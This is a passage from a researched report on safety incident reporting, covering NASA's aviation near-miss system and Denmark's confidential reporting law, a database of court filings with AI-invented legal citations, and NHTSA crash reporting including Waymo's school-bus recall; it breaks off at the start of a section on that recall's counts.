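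## Aviation: near-miss reports and protection for those who file them

An American pilot who drifts from an assigned altitude can report the mistake without giving evidence to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the flying rules and punishes pilots who break them. The report goes to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA pays for the system but doesn't see who filed a report unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

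The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. In December 1974, a TWA airliner had hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Pilots at another airline had met the same hazard earlier and told their company, but according to a NASA presentation (2021), there was no way to share the information with other airlines.

### From a report to an alert

Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) described how NASA handled reports in the first years. Staff first checked whether a report concerned a crime or an accident. They sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, with a copy to the FAA. These reports still carry the reporter's name when they leave NASA, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. Staff also looked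 for dangers that needed an immediate warning, but not for violations of flying rules.

An analyst then read the report and could phone the reporter to ask for details. About 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. Next, the analyst removed the strip with the reporter's name, which NASA returned as proof of filing, and deleted anything else that might identify the person. NASA aimed to do this within 72 hours. Staff coded the anonymous version for a computer database, which they searched for trends, and destroyed the original within 45 days. The drawback of anonymity is that nobody can go back to a pilot a year later with a new question.

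One early report came from a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller had given the pilot a heading and clearance to descend to 3,500 feet, but the minimum safe altitude in the area was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, and it told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. Under the rules for that type of flight, the pilot was responsible for avoiding the mountains, so a sanction record could at most have shown that a pilot had been careless.

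In its first three months, ASRS received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts, according to NASA, or one alert for every 11 reports. The totals have since passed 1.4 million reports and 6,000 alerts, or about one for every 230. Later reports may mostly describe hazards the FAA already knows about, but analysts may also be missing some new ones. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a paper, mentions an FAA and NASA evaluation that found the alert process needed improvement.

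### Which penalties the FAA waives

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The first is that the FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, to discipline anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. The second applies when the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, such as from a controller. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the case meets four conditions, which NASA lists for reporters:

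- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.
- The pilot sent the report to NASA within 10 days.

The finding of a violation stays on record, according to Rotor & Wing International, and can make the pilot ineligible for the waiver if they commit another violation within five years. The waiver also doesn't cover certificate revocation.

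A pilot can't always predict whether the waiver will apply. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, agreed that a pilot had not acted deliberately but upheld a ruling that the violation was not inadvertent. The FAA still could not have used the pilot's report as evidence.

### Evidence that fear keeps people quiet

American regulators had tried immunity before. In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board granted it to pilots who reported near misses, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). The Board ended the programme about three years later because new reports had become repetitive, as a later FAA notice recorded.

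By 1968 the FAA suspected that fear of punishment was hiding many near collisions. In its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA promised not to punish anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if an investigation found a violation. The promise was meant to last a year. The FAA described the reporting as successful and extended the promise twice, but withdrew it on 31 December 1971, according to *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972).

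Eisenbraun says reports fell so sharply after immunity ended that they were no longer useful, but wrongly dates the end of immunity to about a year after it began. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from testimony at a 1979 congressional hearing where witnesses were arguing for immunity in another programme. Neither Eisenbraun nor the FAA's circulars gives counts from before and after the change. The FAA also cancelled its reporting form on the day immunity ended and had already taken steps to reduce the risk of collisions, so the fall could reflect fear of punishment, inconvenience or fewer near misses.

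The early history of ASRS suggests that reporters also care who receives their reports. The FAA started a programme in 1975 and promised to waive penalties, but pilots distrusted the agency and most aviation organisations opposed the scheme. After NASA took over, the number of reports rose about tenfold. Both programmes offered a waiver, so fear of penalties can't explain the whole increase. The change of recipient may not explain all of it either, because the organisations had by then agreed to recommend the system to their members.

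Immunity can't remove every reason people don't report. Hudson's *Drawing the Line* points out that they may also fear looking unprofessional or bringing news their superiors don't want to hear.

### Denmark's confidential reporting law

In 1997 Denmark's aviation regulator had to release the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. The penalties had not changed, so the fall suggests that publicity alone can discourage reporting. But accident investigators also stopped passing on extra information, and two yearly totals can't show whether reports were already falling.

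Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001 to require pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and airports to report certain incidents. Anyone who does so within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline over the incident. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists the exceptions, including accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, and alcohol or drug abuse. Failing to report or revealing a reporter's identity can lead to a fine. An employer may still retrain a controller or take one off duty for safety reasons, but not as a punishment.

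Pilots' reports of operational incidents rose by more than 75% in the reporting system's first two years, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About a quarter came from air traffic control, and these included many types of incident that staff had not reported before.

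The increase doesn't prove that immunity works, because reporting became compulsory at the same time, and even a pilot who had never feared punishment would have had to report more incidents. Most of the gain could also have come from restoring the confidentiality that reporters had lost, if pilots' reports had halved by 1998 and stayed at that level until 2001. A rise of 75% would then have left them at 88% of the 1996 figure.

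A similar fall reportedly followed a prosecution in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off in Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. A court found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, linked the case to a 50% drop in incident reports, according to the journalist Moxon. If so, the prospect of a trial was enough to deter people from reporting, even without punishment. The argument would be stronger if Eurocontrol had compared the Netherlands with countries where nobody had faced prosecution.

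### The objection that violators escape

In 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond tried to end ASRS's waiver of penalties. At the time, one person's report protected everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA stopped investigating once it learned that a report existed. Bond told Congress that this had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. By those figures, the waiver stopped about a quarter of the cases. Bond also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

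That airline's pilots were doing what anyone trying to learn about near misses would want, though it would look like abuse of the system to someone trying to punish violators.

Congressman John Burton, who chaired the committee overseeing the FAA, disputed Bond's figures. In about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed. In another 40%, Burton found problems with the FAA's equipment or procedures. A separate check covered about 3,300 incidents the FAA had asked NASA about in 1978. Only 175 had a report on file, and 21 of those involved deliberate acts or other matters the waiver did not cover.

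Bond also cited a 22% fall in enforcement actions against airlines and their staff, even though traffic grew. That fall may have weakened deterrence, but it doesn't show that pilots broke more rules, since the waiver would have reduced the number of cases even if pilots' behaviour hadn't changed.

The two sides compromised later that year. The waiver now protected only the person who filed the report, who had to prove they had filed it within 10 days. The FAA would now finish its investigation and could record a violation. People who had already broken a rule since the programme began could not use the waiver, though this was later narrowed to violations in the previous five years. The waiver still did not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

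Reports to ASRS increased after protection was narrowed, from more than 5,000 a year to about 32,000 in 1997. Some of the increase may have come from several people reporting the same incident. Eisenbraun had predicted this, because a co-pilot could no longer rely on the captain's report for protection.

Under this compromise, a pilot who reports a dangerous but honest mistake can still avoid a suspension that a colleague who didn't file would have to serve. This seems reasonable in exchange for a description of how the mistake happened, particularly when the FAA can still use other evidence to act against reckless or incompetent pilots.

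### Why near-miss counts make poor safety statistics

NASA warns users of its database not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports. For example, Newsday found at least 25 reports of near midair collisions over Long Island and Queens in six years. Thirteen involved commercial passenger planes, and in eight of those the other aircraft was a drone. Those eight reports are a good reason to look into drones near New York's airports, but they can't be used to calculate the chance of meeting one on a flight.

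The FAA once drew the wrong conclusion from an incomplete count of near collisions. President Reagan's government fired three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers after a strike in 1981, and the FAA then cited falling near-miss reports as a sign that flying was still safe. According to Moore (1987) in *Aviation Safety*, a consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions, and many of those reports had never reached the agency's database. The FAA then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589, and admitted that near misses had been rising since the strike.

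The pilots had reported these incidents, but their reports got lost inside the FAA. Better protection for reporters would not have helped.

Even a complete list of reports would have been hard to interpret, because the FAA accepted any encounter that a pilot believed was a near miss, whatever the distance between the aircraft. In 1985 pilots reported 758 near collisions, but the 24 actual midair collisions that year were the second-lowest total in 20 years. GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions* later found that the FAA had mixed success using these reports to judge whether its safety measures were working.

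Asking pilots directly is one way around the problem. A NASA study based on interviews with pilots found that near collisions and runway interference happened far more often than officials had recognised, according to NPR's *NASA Study Raises Concerns About Air Safety* (2007). NASA, which had kept pilots' names secret for three decades, at first withheld the results because it feared they would alarm passengers and hurt airlines' profits.

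It is also hard to test whether ASRS made flying safer. Pilot-reported near collisions fell from 758 in 1985 to 102 in 2011, according to *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, but airliners also acquired collision-warning equipment in those years. Every airline could read ASRS alerts, so there is no comparison group. In 1979 Bond said that the FAA's regional directors had learned nothing important from ASRS. The Las Vegas case suggests otherwise, but a few corrected hazards aren't enough to determine how much of the fall in accidents was due to ASRS.

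Smaller claims about near-miss reporting are easier to check. Reports in Denmark showed that private planes kept entering runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator ran a safety campaign in late 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The rise may have come from pilots paying more attention to the problem. The fall is more likely to be real, because the reporting system as a whole was still receiving about 3,700 reports a year on average.

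### Close encounters near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB examined records of 944,179 commercial flights arriving or departing there between October 2021 and December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions when a plane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

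Unlike most near-miss counts, these can be turned into rates. There were about 16 close encounters for every 1,000 flights. The 85 most serious amounted to one for every 11,000 flights, or about two a month. Many of the encounters may have broken no rule, since controllers could let helicopter pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding other aircraft, so a list of penalties would not have shown most of the danger.

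In its final findings, in January 2026, the NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA. The agency had placed a helicopter route too close to the path of landing planes, had not regularly reviewed its routes or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The NTSB also criticised the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see one another.

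More reports would probably not have prevented this accident, because the FAA was not using the data it already had. Hospitals also often record harm to patients without changing anything afterwards. One remedy is to decide in advance how many close encounters will trigger a review of a route, and to name the official who must carry out the review. Another is to investigate individual near misses as if they were accidents. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Partners and Programs*, found early signs that NTSB investigations of this kind led to fixes quickly, at least locally, while large-scale data analysis could take years to produce results.

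### When the reporter is an AI company

A pilot who files a report is an individual with a career to protect, but reports about AI failures often come from the company that built the system. Aviation treats companies differently. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2006), airlines and manufacturers disclose apparent violations to the FAA, so the regulator knows who they are. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA can refuse to apply the program and shut a company down if it doubts the company is qualified to operate. An AI regulator might want the same power, and it would need to know which company had to fix the fault.

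Removing company and model names would also work less well for AI. Before aviation organisations agreed to support ASRS, they had NASA leave airlines' names and aircraft models out of the database. NASA could still learn a lot about human error from the remaining data. But a report of an AI failure is much less useful without the model and version, and so few companies build the most capable models that a detailed description might identify the developer anyway. It would make more sense to remove employees' names and keep the model's name.

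The ASRS waiver protects pilots from government penalties, but an engineer who reports a dangerous AI model may be more afraid of getting fired. Denmark's air traffic control company, Naviair, addresses part of this problem by keeping reports in a locked compartment that only its safety investigators can open. The investigators may give a reporter's name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about competence. An AI company could do the same, but employees would have to trust investigators who worked for the same employer. An outside body like NASA, with no power to punish anyone, would be easier to trust.

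Some of the waiver's conditions would also need to change. A pilot can easily go five years without a violation, but a company with millions of users and many products might break some rule every year and never qualify. The condition would work better if it applied only to repeated failures of the same kind. "Inadvertent" is also harder to define for a company. If a developer's tests reveal a fault and managers release the model anyway, the resulting harm may be unintended, but the release was deliberate. A waiver that covered such cases would let the company avoid a penalty for a risk it chose to take by reporting the incident.

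Pilots also report because they could die in the next accident, a reason companies don't have. A developer may lose customers by reporting a failure and gain little if its competitors learn from the report. Confidentiality may therefore not be enough, and lawmakers may also need penalties for not reporting, as Denmark has. They would also need a way to find unreported failures. At Reagan National, flight-tracking data showed close encounters whether or not a pilot had filed a report. An AI developer's logs could likewise show unreported failures, as well as how many times people had used the system.

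## Lawyers who filed citations invented by AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes invent court cases, with names and quotations. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the airline questioned these decisions, the lawyers produced copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases instead of correcting the record. *Mata* is one of the earliest entries in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database now the main source of evidence on AI errors in court.

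### How a case enters the database

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025, after noticing while teaching how little data existed on such errors. It held 486 cases in October 2025 (Cronkite News, 2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by late November 2026. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

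Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The database is not meant to cover every fake citation.

The database includes cases whether or not they led to a penalty. Willison (2025) described it as a list of lawyers whom courts had caught and usually disciplined, but most entries no longer fit that description. Vaquill, a legal-data company, counted 1,492 American entries among the 2,184 in the database on 12 October 2026. Of the American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Among the lawyers' entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a payment, so more than half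 recorded neither, even if none recorded both.

The database is broader than a sanction record because a warning is enough for a case to be included. But a judge still has to notice the error and write about it, which an incident record would not require.

### Types of error and penalties

Many of the 50 latest decisions in Charlotin's list at the end of May 2026 involved more than one type of error, and two had none listed.

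| Type of error | Entries with this error | Entries with only this error |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case, law or document | 42 | 12 |
| False quotation | 14 | 4 |
| Misstated case or law | 28 | 1 |

Thirty of the 50 decisions concerned people representing themselves. Seventeen ended with only a warning or admonishment, and 11 recorded no outcome. In another five, the court had ordered a lawyer to explain why it should not impose a penalty. Courts ordered someone to pay in only five.

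Among American lawyers who had to pay, the median was $3,000 and the maximum $110,204, counting both fines and opponents' legal fees, according to Vaquill. Judges also disagree about what penalty an error deserves. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, though a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those in other recent cases. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over one brief but fined only two of them, so a list of fines would omit the third.

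Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, argues that judges have lost patience, but the article's figures, taken from the database, don't show courts becoming stricter. American courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 cases in 2026 up to 27 July (9%). Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a penalty, so the real fall may be smaller.

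### Which lawyers appear in the database

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which courts or opponents blamed AI for errors in a lawyer's filing. They involved 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 50% were solo practices and another 40% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defendant's in 31%. Most of the rest were matters such as bankruptcies, where those labels don't fit well.

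Small practices are also over-represented in ordinary bar discipline, and some of the same explanations may apply here. The cost of research databases may matter too. The lawyers in *Mata* said they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. But Pfefferkorn notes that small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would make up much of any sample. Determining whether they misuse AI more often would require data on how many AI-assisted briefs are filed by firms of each size.

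The difference between plaintiffs and defendants is also hard to interpret. Plaintiffs' lawyers may rely on AI more, or defendants may more often have the money to check an opponent's citations. Large firms make these errors too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions invented material in filings by prominent firms as recently as April 2026.

Pfefferkorn left out 160 cases in which people represented themselves. Such people are the majority in the database, but bar discipline does not apply to them, and they often can't afford the legal databases they would need to check a citation.

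### How often the tools make errors

Researchers can also test the tools directly, without waiting for a judge to find a mistake. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a Stanford study first released in 2024, tested commercial research products that search legal sources and write answers from the results. Vendors had claimed that this method avoided or eliminated invented material. According to Demir's summary in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the products still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Those products are now old, so the figures are mainly useful as a warning about vendors' claims.

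In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They gave every model the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

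These rates matter more in a brief with many citations. If each citation has an independent chance *p* of being invented, the chance that a brief with *n* citations contains at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing an invented case at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher one. Errors probably cluster in particular briefs, which would reduce both figures. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document, so a brief can become more likely to contain an invented case even if the error rate per citation stays the same.

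Demir tested models for a subtler error, in which a real case is cited for something it did not decide. The models read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several descriptions matched the case it cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct description with a "none of these" option. The six text-generating models chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those questions. Demir mostly used inexpensive models with little or no reasoning time, so the best models of 2026 might do considerably better.

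### Errors that are easy or hard to prove

A judge can often establish that a case is invented by looking it up and finding nothing, but a lookup can also miss a real case. Liu and colleagues' test material included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, failed to find. One AI checker, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 66% of them. To expose a false quotation, someone has to search the text of the decision. It is harder still to show that a lawyer misstated a holding, the legal point a court decided, because someone has to read the decision and lawyers can honestly disagree about what it means.

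This probably explains why only one of the 50 May entries had misstatement as its sole error. Of the 28 entries with a misstated case or law, 26 also contained something invented. Demir counts 933 matters, out of 2,203 in the whole database, in which someone cited a real authority for something it did not support. Many of those misstatements may have been noticed only because an invented case had made the judge or opponent suspicious. A brief that misreads six real cases would be much less likely to attract attention.

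Automated checkers could reduce this gap. In Liu and colleagues' test, a checker using GPT-5 found 83% of misstated holdings but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are often available only in paid databases. About 59% of its warnings were false alarms. For a checker using Claude Opus 4.8, the false alarm rate was 24%, but it missed 37% of the errors. A court using either checker would still have to read the cases.

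Lawyers who correct a filing sometimes remove the visible signs of fabrication but leave the errors. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted revising a brief with AI without checking its citations. Their corrected version dropped the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. According to Vaquill, an Oregon court called a similar correction a coverup because the lawyers had deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that depended on them.

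AI can also miss a relevant case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should cover omitted authorities as well as invented ones. None of the 50 May entries recorded an omission. An opponent may point out a missing case, but the omission could also result from poor research or a deliberate choice, and it leaves nothing false in the brief that could be traced to AI.

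The database also omits errors in contracts, letters of advice and other work that never reaches a court, as well as many errors that do reach one. In early 2025 the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) found 11 cases of invented material on Westlaw, a commercial database, but only one was from a state trial court. State trial courts handle the overwhelming majority of American cases, but Westlaw rarely includes their opinions.

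### Why the count rose, and why it may be falling

The database grew nearly fivefold between October 2025 and November 2026. More people using AI for legal work could account for much of that growth, but nobody counts AI-assisted filings. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 American entries with the 40 million cases filed since 2023, a rate of one per 41,000. Clio acknowledges that this includes only the errors someone caught. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI, so the rate for AI-assisted work must be higher.

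People have also become better at finding and reporting these decisions. More than 20 of the 50 May entries credit an outside contributor, and one person, Jesse Schaefer, supplied 12. Without Schaefer's submissions, the count could have been about a quarter lower with no change in what lawyers filed. Changes in search tools can also affect the count. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a Westlaw alert for such cases that stopped working around the time Westlaw changed the wording of its warnings about them.

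Some of the growth could reflect worse practice. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days. But no one has measured how often lawyers checked their citations before AI or check them now.

In 2026 the number of cases seems to have started falling, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November Charlotin had found 117 for the fourth. Charlotin, who thinks there are not that many cases overall, attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. This is plausible, and Liu and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.1, so their results don't rule it out. Giving 2026 models the same 92 tasks would be a good way to check.

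Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The database gained 729 entries between 17 May and 10 October 2026. If courts issued decisions at an even pace within each quarter, only about 610 of the decisions known by late November date from that period, so at least 120 of the new entries were for earlier decisions. Recent quarters will probably gain cases in the same way. Court orders can also come long after the filing, as with the Delaware brief with three responsible lawyers, which dated from 2025 but led to fines in late 2026.

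Errors may also be getting harder for courts to spot. In February 2026 a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If models invent fewer cases but misread as many real ones, the database could shrink while much of the harm continues.

An audit that doesn't depend on complaints would help settle this. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction. Courts could check a random sample of briefs in the same way. They would need older briefs for comparison, because Liu and colleagues' checker found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers made before language models were in use.

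### What court orders leave out about the software

Most orders reveal little about the AI system that made the error. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers named a tool. About 57 of these named ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 named Claude, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. These numbers don't show which tools are safer, because nobody knows how much lawyers use each one.

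Courts can punish a lawyer without identifying the tool, because whoever signs a filing is responsible for its contents. A federal court in Florida suspended Thomas Neusom for a year, although he said only that AI "may have" been involved and Charlotin's database lists the tool as unidentified. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer named two legal research products among her sources. According to Vaquill, the court fined her $2,500 without finding which, if either, had produced the errors. In a South Dakota case in Charlotin's database, the court inferred AI use from a document's formatting.

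The cause of an error matters for preventing the next one. A chatbot may invent a case, and the remedy is to give it access to a legal database. A research product already has that access but may still describe a real case wrongly. Other errors have nothing to do with case law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony, which a citation checker would not have caught.

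Occasionally an order explains how the error happened. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose law clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The filing still contained seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the decisions they came from. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. The clerk had caught the first errors before filing, a near miss that became public only because the second draft also contained errors.

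Courts give lawyers some reason to be open about an error once it comes to light. In *Fletcher* the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. This protects lawyers less than NASA's reporting system protects pilots, because the lawyer has to admit the mistake to the same judge who will decide the penalty. Judges could learn more from the cases they already have by asking for the model's name and version, the prompt and the original answer. Some prompts would contain clients' confidential information, so lawyers might have to remove it first or show the material only to the judge.

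## Self-driving cars: crash reports, traffic violations and recalls

In the United States, collisions and traffic violations by driverless taxis usually enter different records. A company whose taxi hits a parked car must report the collision to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. If a taxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, it has only broken a traffic law, and a police officer or a camera has to catch it.

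### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 because it had no consistent way to learn about crashes involving automated vehicles. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving at least in some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires a human driver to watch the road the whole time.

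A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. This includes crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, someone taken to hospital, an air bag going off, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
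| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or hit something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

A driverless taxi company must report a crash even if it wasn't at fault, for example when a human driver runs into the back of its taxi at a red light and causes $2,000 of damage. It must also report a crash between other vehicles if someone alleges that its car contributed, such as by braking suddenly. A news story or a customer's complaint is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company hasn't checked it.

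Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. In its May 2026 statement, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS) and Level 2 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, NHTSA explained that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. It added that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash anyway. The amendment also removed the requirement to report tow-aways involving Level 2 systems, and minor bumps in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car. Companies no longer have to file monthly when they have nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that they will spend about 12,000 fewer hours a year on paperwork.

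These changes make it risky to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025. The count could fall only because companies no longer have to report crashes that do no more than scratch a bumper.

The two technologies are also hard to compare using crash reports. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and at most 3,700 for Level 2 systems, although Level 2 systems are in millions of cars and driverless fleets are tiny. The reporting threshold for Level 2 is higher, and manufacturers often don't learn of crashes in cars they have sold. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than a competitor only because it learns of more of them.

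### Crashes per mile

NHTSA's data don't show how many vehicles companies run or how far those vehicles travel, because it doesn't require companies to report either. Companies can also ask it to withhold three items from the public: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. A researcher trying to identify how a system failed would want all three. Without them, the researcher may learn that a car hit a cyclist on a wet road but not which software was driving or what it did wrong.

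Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage, so its crash rate can be calculated. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They divided the number of Waymo crashes in the NHTSA data by the miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They estimated human crash rates in the same cities from police records and traffic volumes, and raised the human injury rates to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's rate of crashes that injured a pedestrian was 92% lower than the human rate. For cyclists it was 82% lower, and for collisions between vehicles at intersections 96% lower.

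The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, but outsiders can check the list of crashes. The allowance for unreported human crashes is open to dispute, though it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Even if it had raised the human rate by half, removing it would still leave Waymo's pedestrian rate 88% lower than the human rate. The figures for serious injuries are less certain because there were so few.

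Such a study can only count what companies have to report. If a car drives past a school bus while children are crossing but doesn't hit them, the incident appears in the study only as miles driven without a crash.

### Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and other drivers must generally wait. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on after stopping for a bus, while the arm was still out.

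The company later explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update released on 20 August, and widely installed by mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car to clear the road.

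Waymo's own monitoring found what the company now considers the first case, on 22 September. There was no collision, so the Standing General Order didn't require a report. On the same date, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus and down its left side while students were getting off. A news report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which announced the investigation, listed one incident, no crashes and no reports from the manufacturer. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been other incidents.

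Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses illegally in Austin, Texas, where the buses carry cameras that film such violations. According to Education Week (2026), the school district reported the violations to the police. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD told Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. In one case a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets for several hours each morning and afternoon.

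Waymo refused, and a district spokesperson told Community Impact that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (*Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo had installed new software on all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November and believed that they now handled school buses better than human drivers do.

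In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo on 24 November about the district's letter, the 19 incidents and the software fix. Waymo decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo owned all the vehicles and had already updated them, so no owner had to bring one in. The recall was useful because it explained publicly that a car had driven on to get out of the way. Bus cameras could show only that it had driven on.

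### What the counts show about the fix

The published counts differ because they cover different periods and different things:

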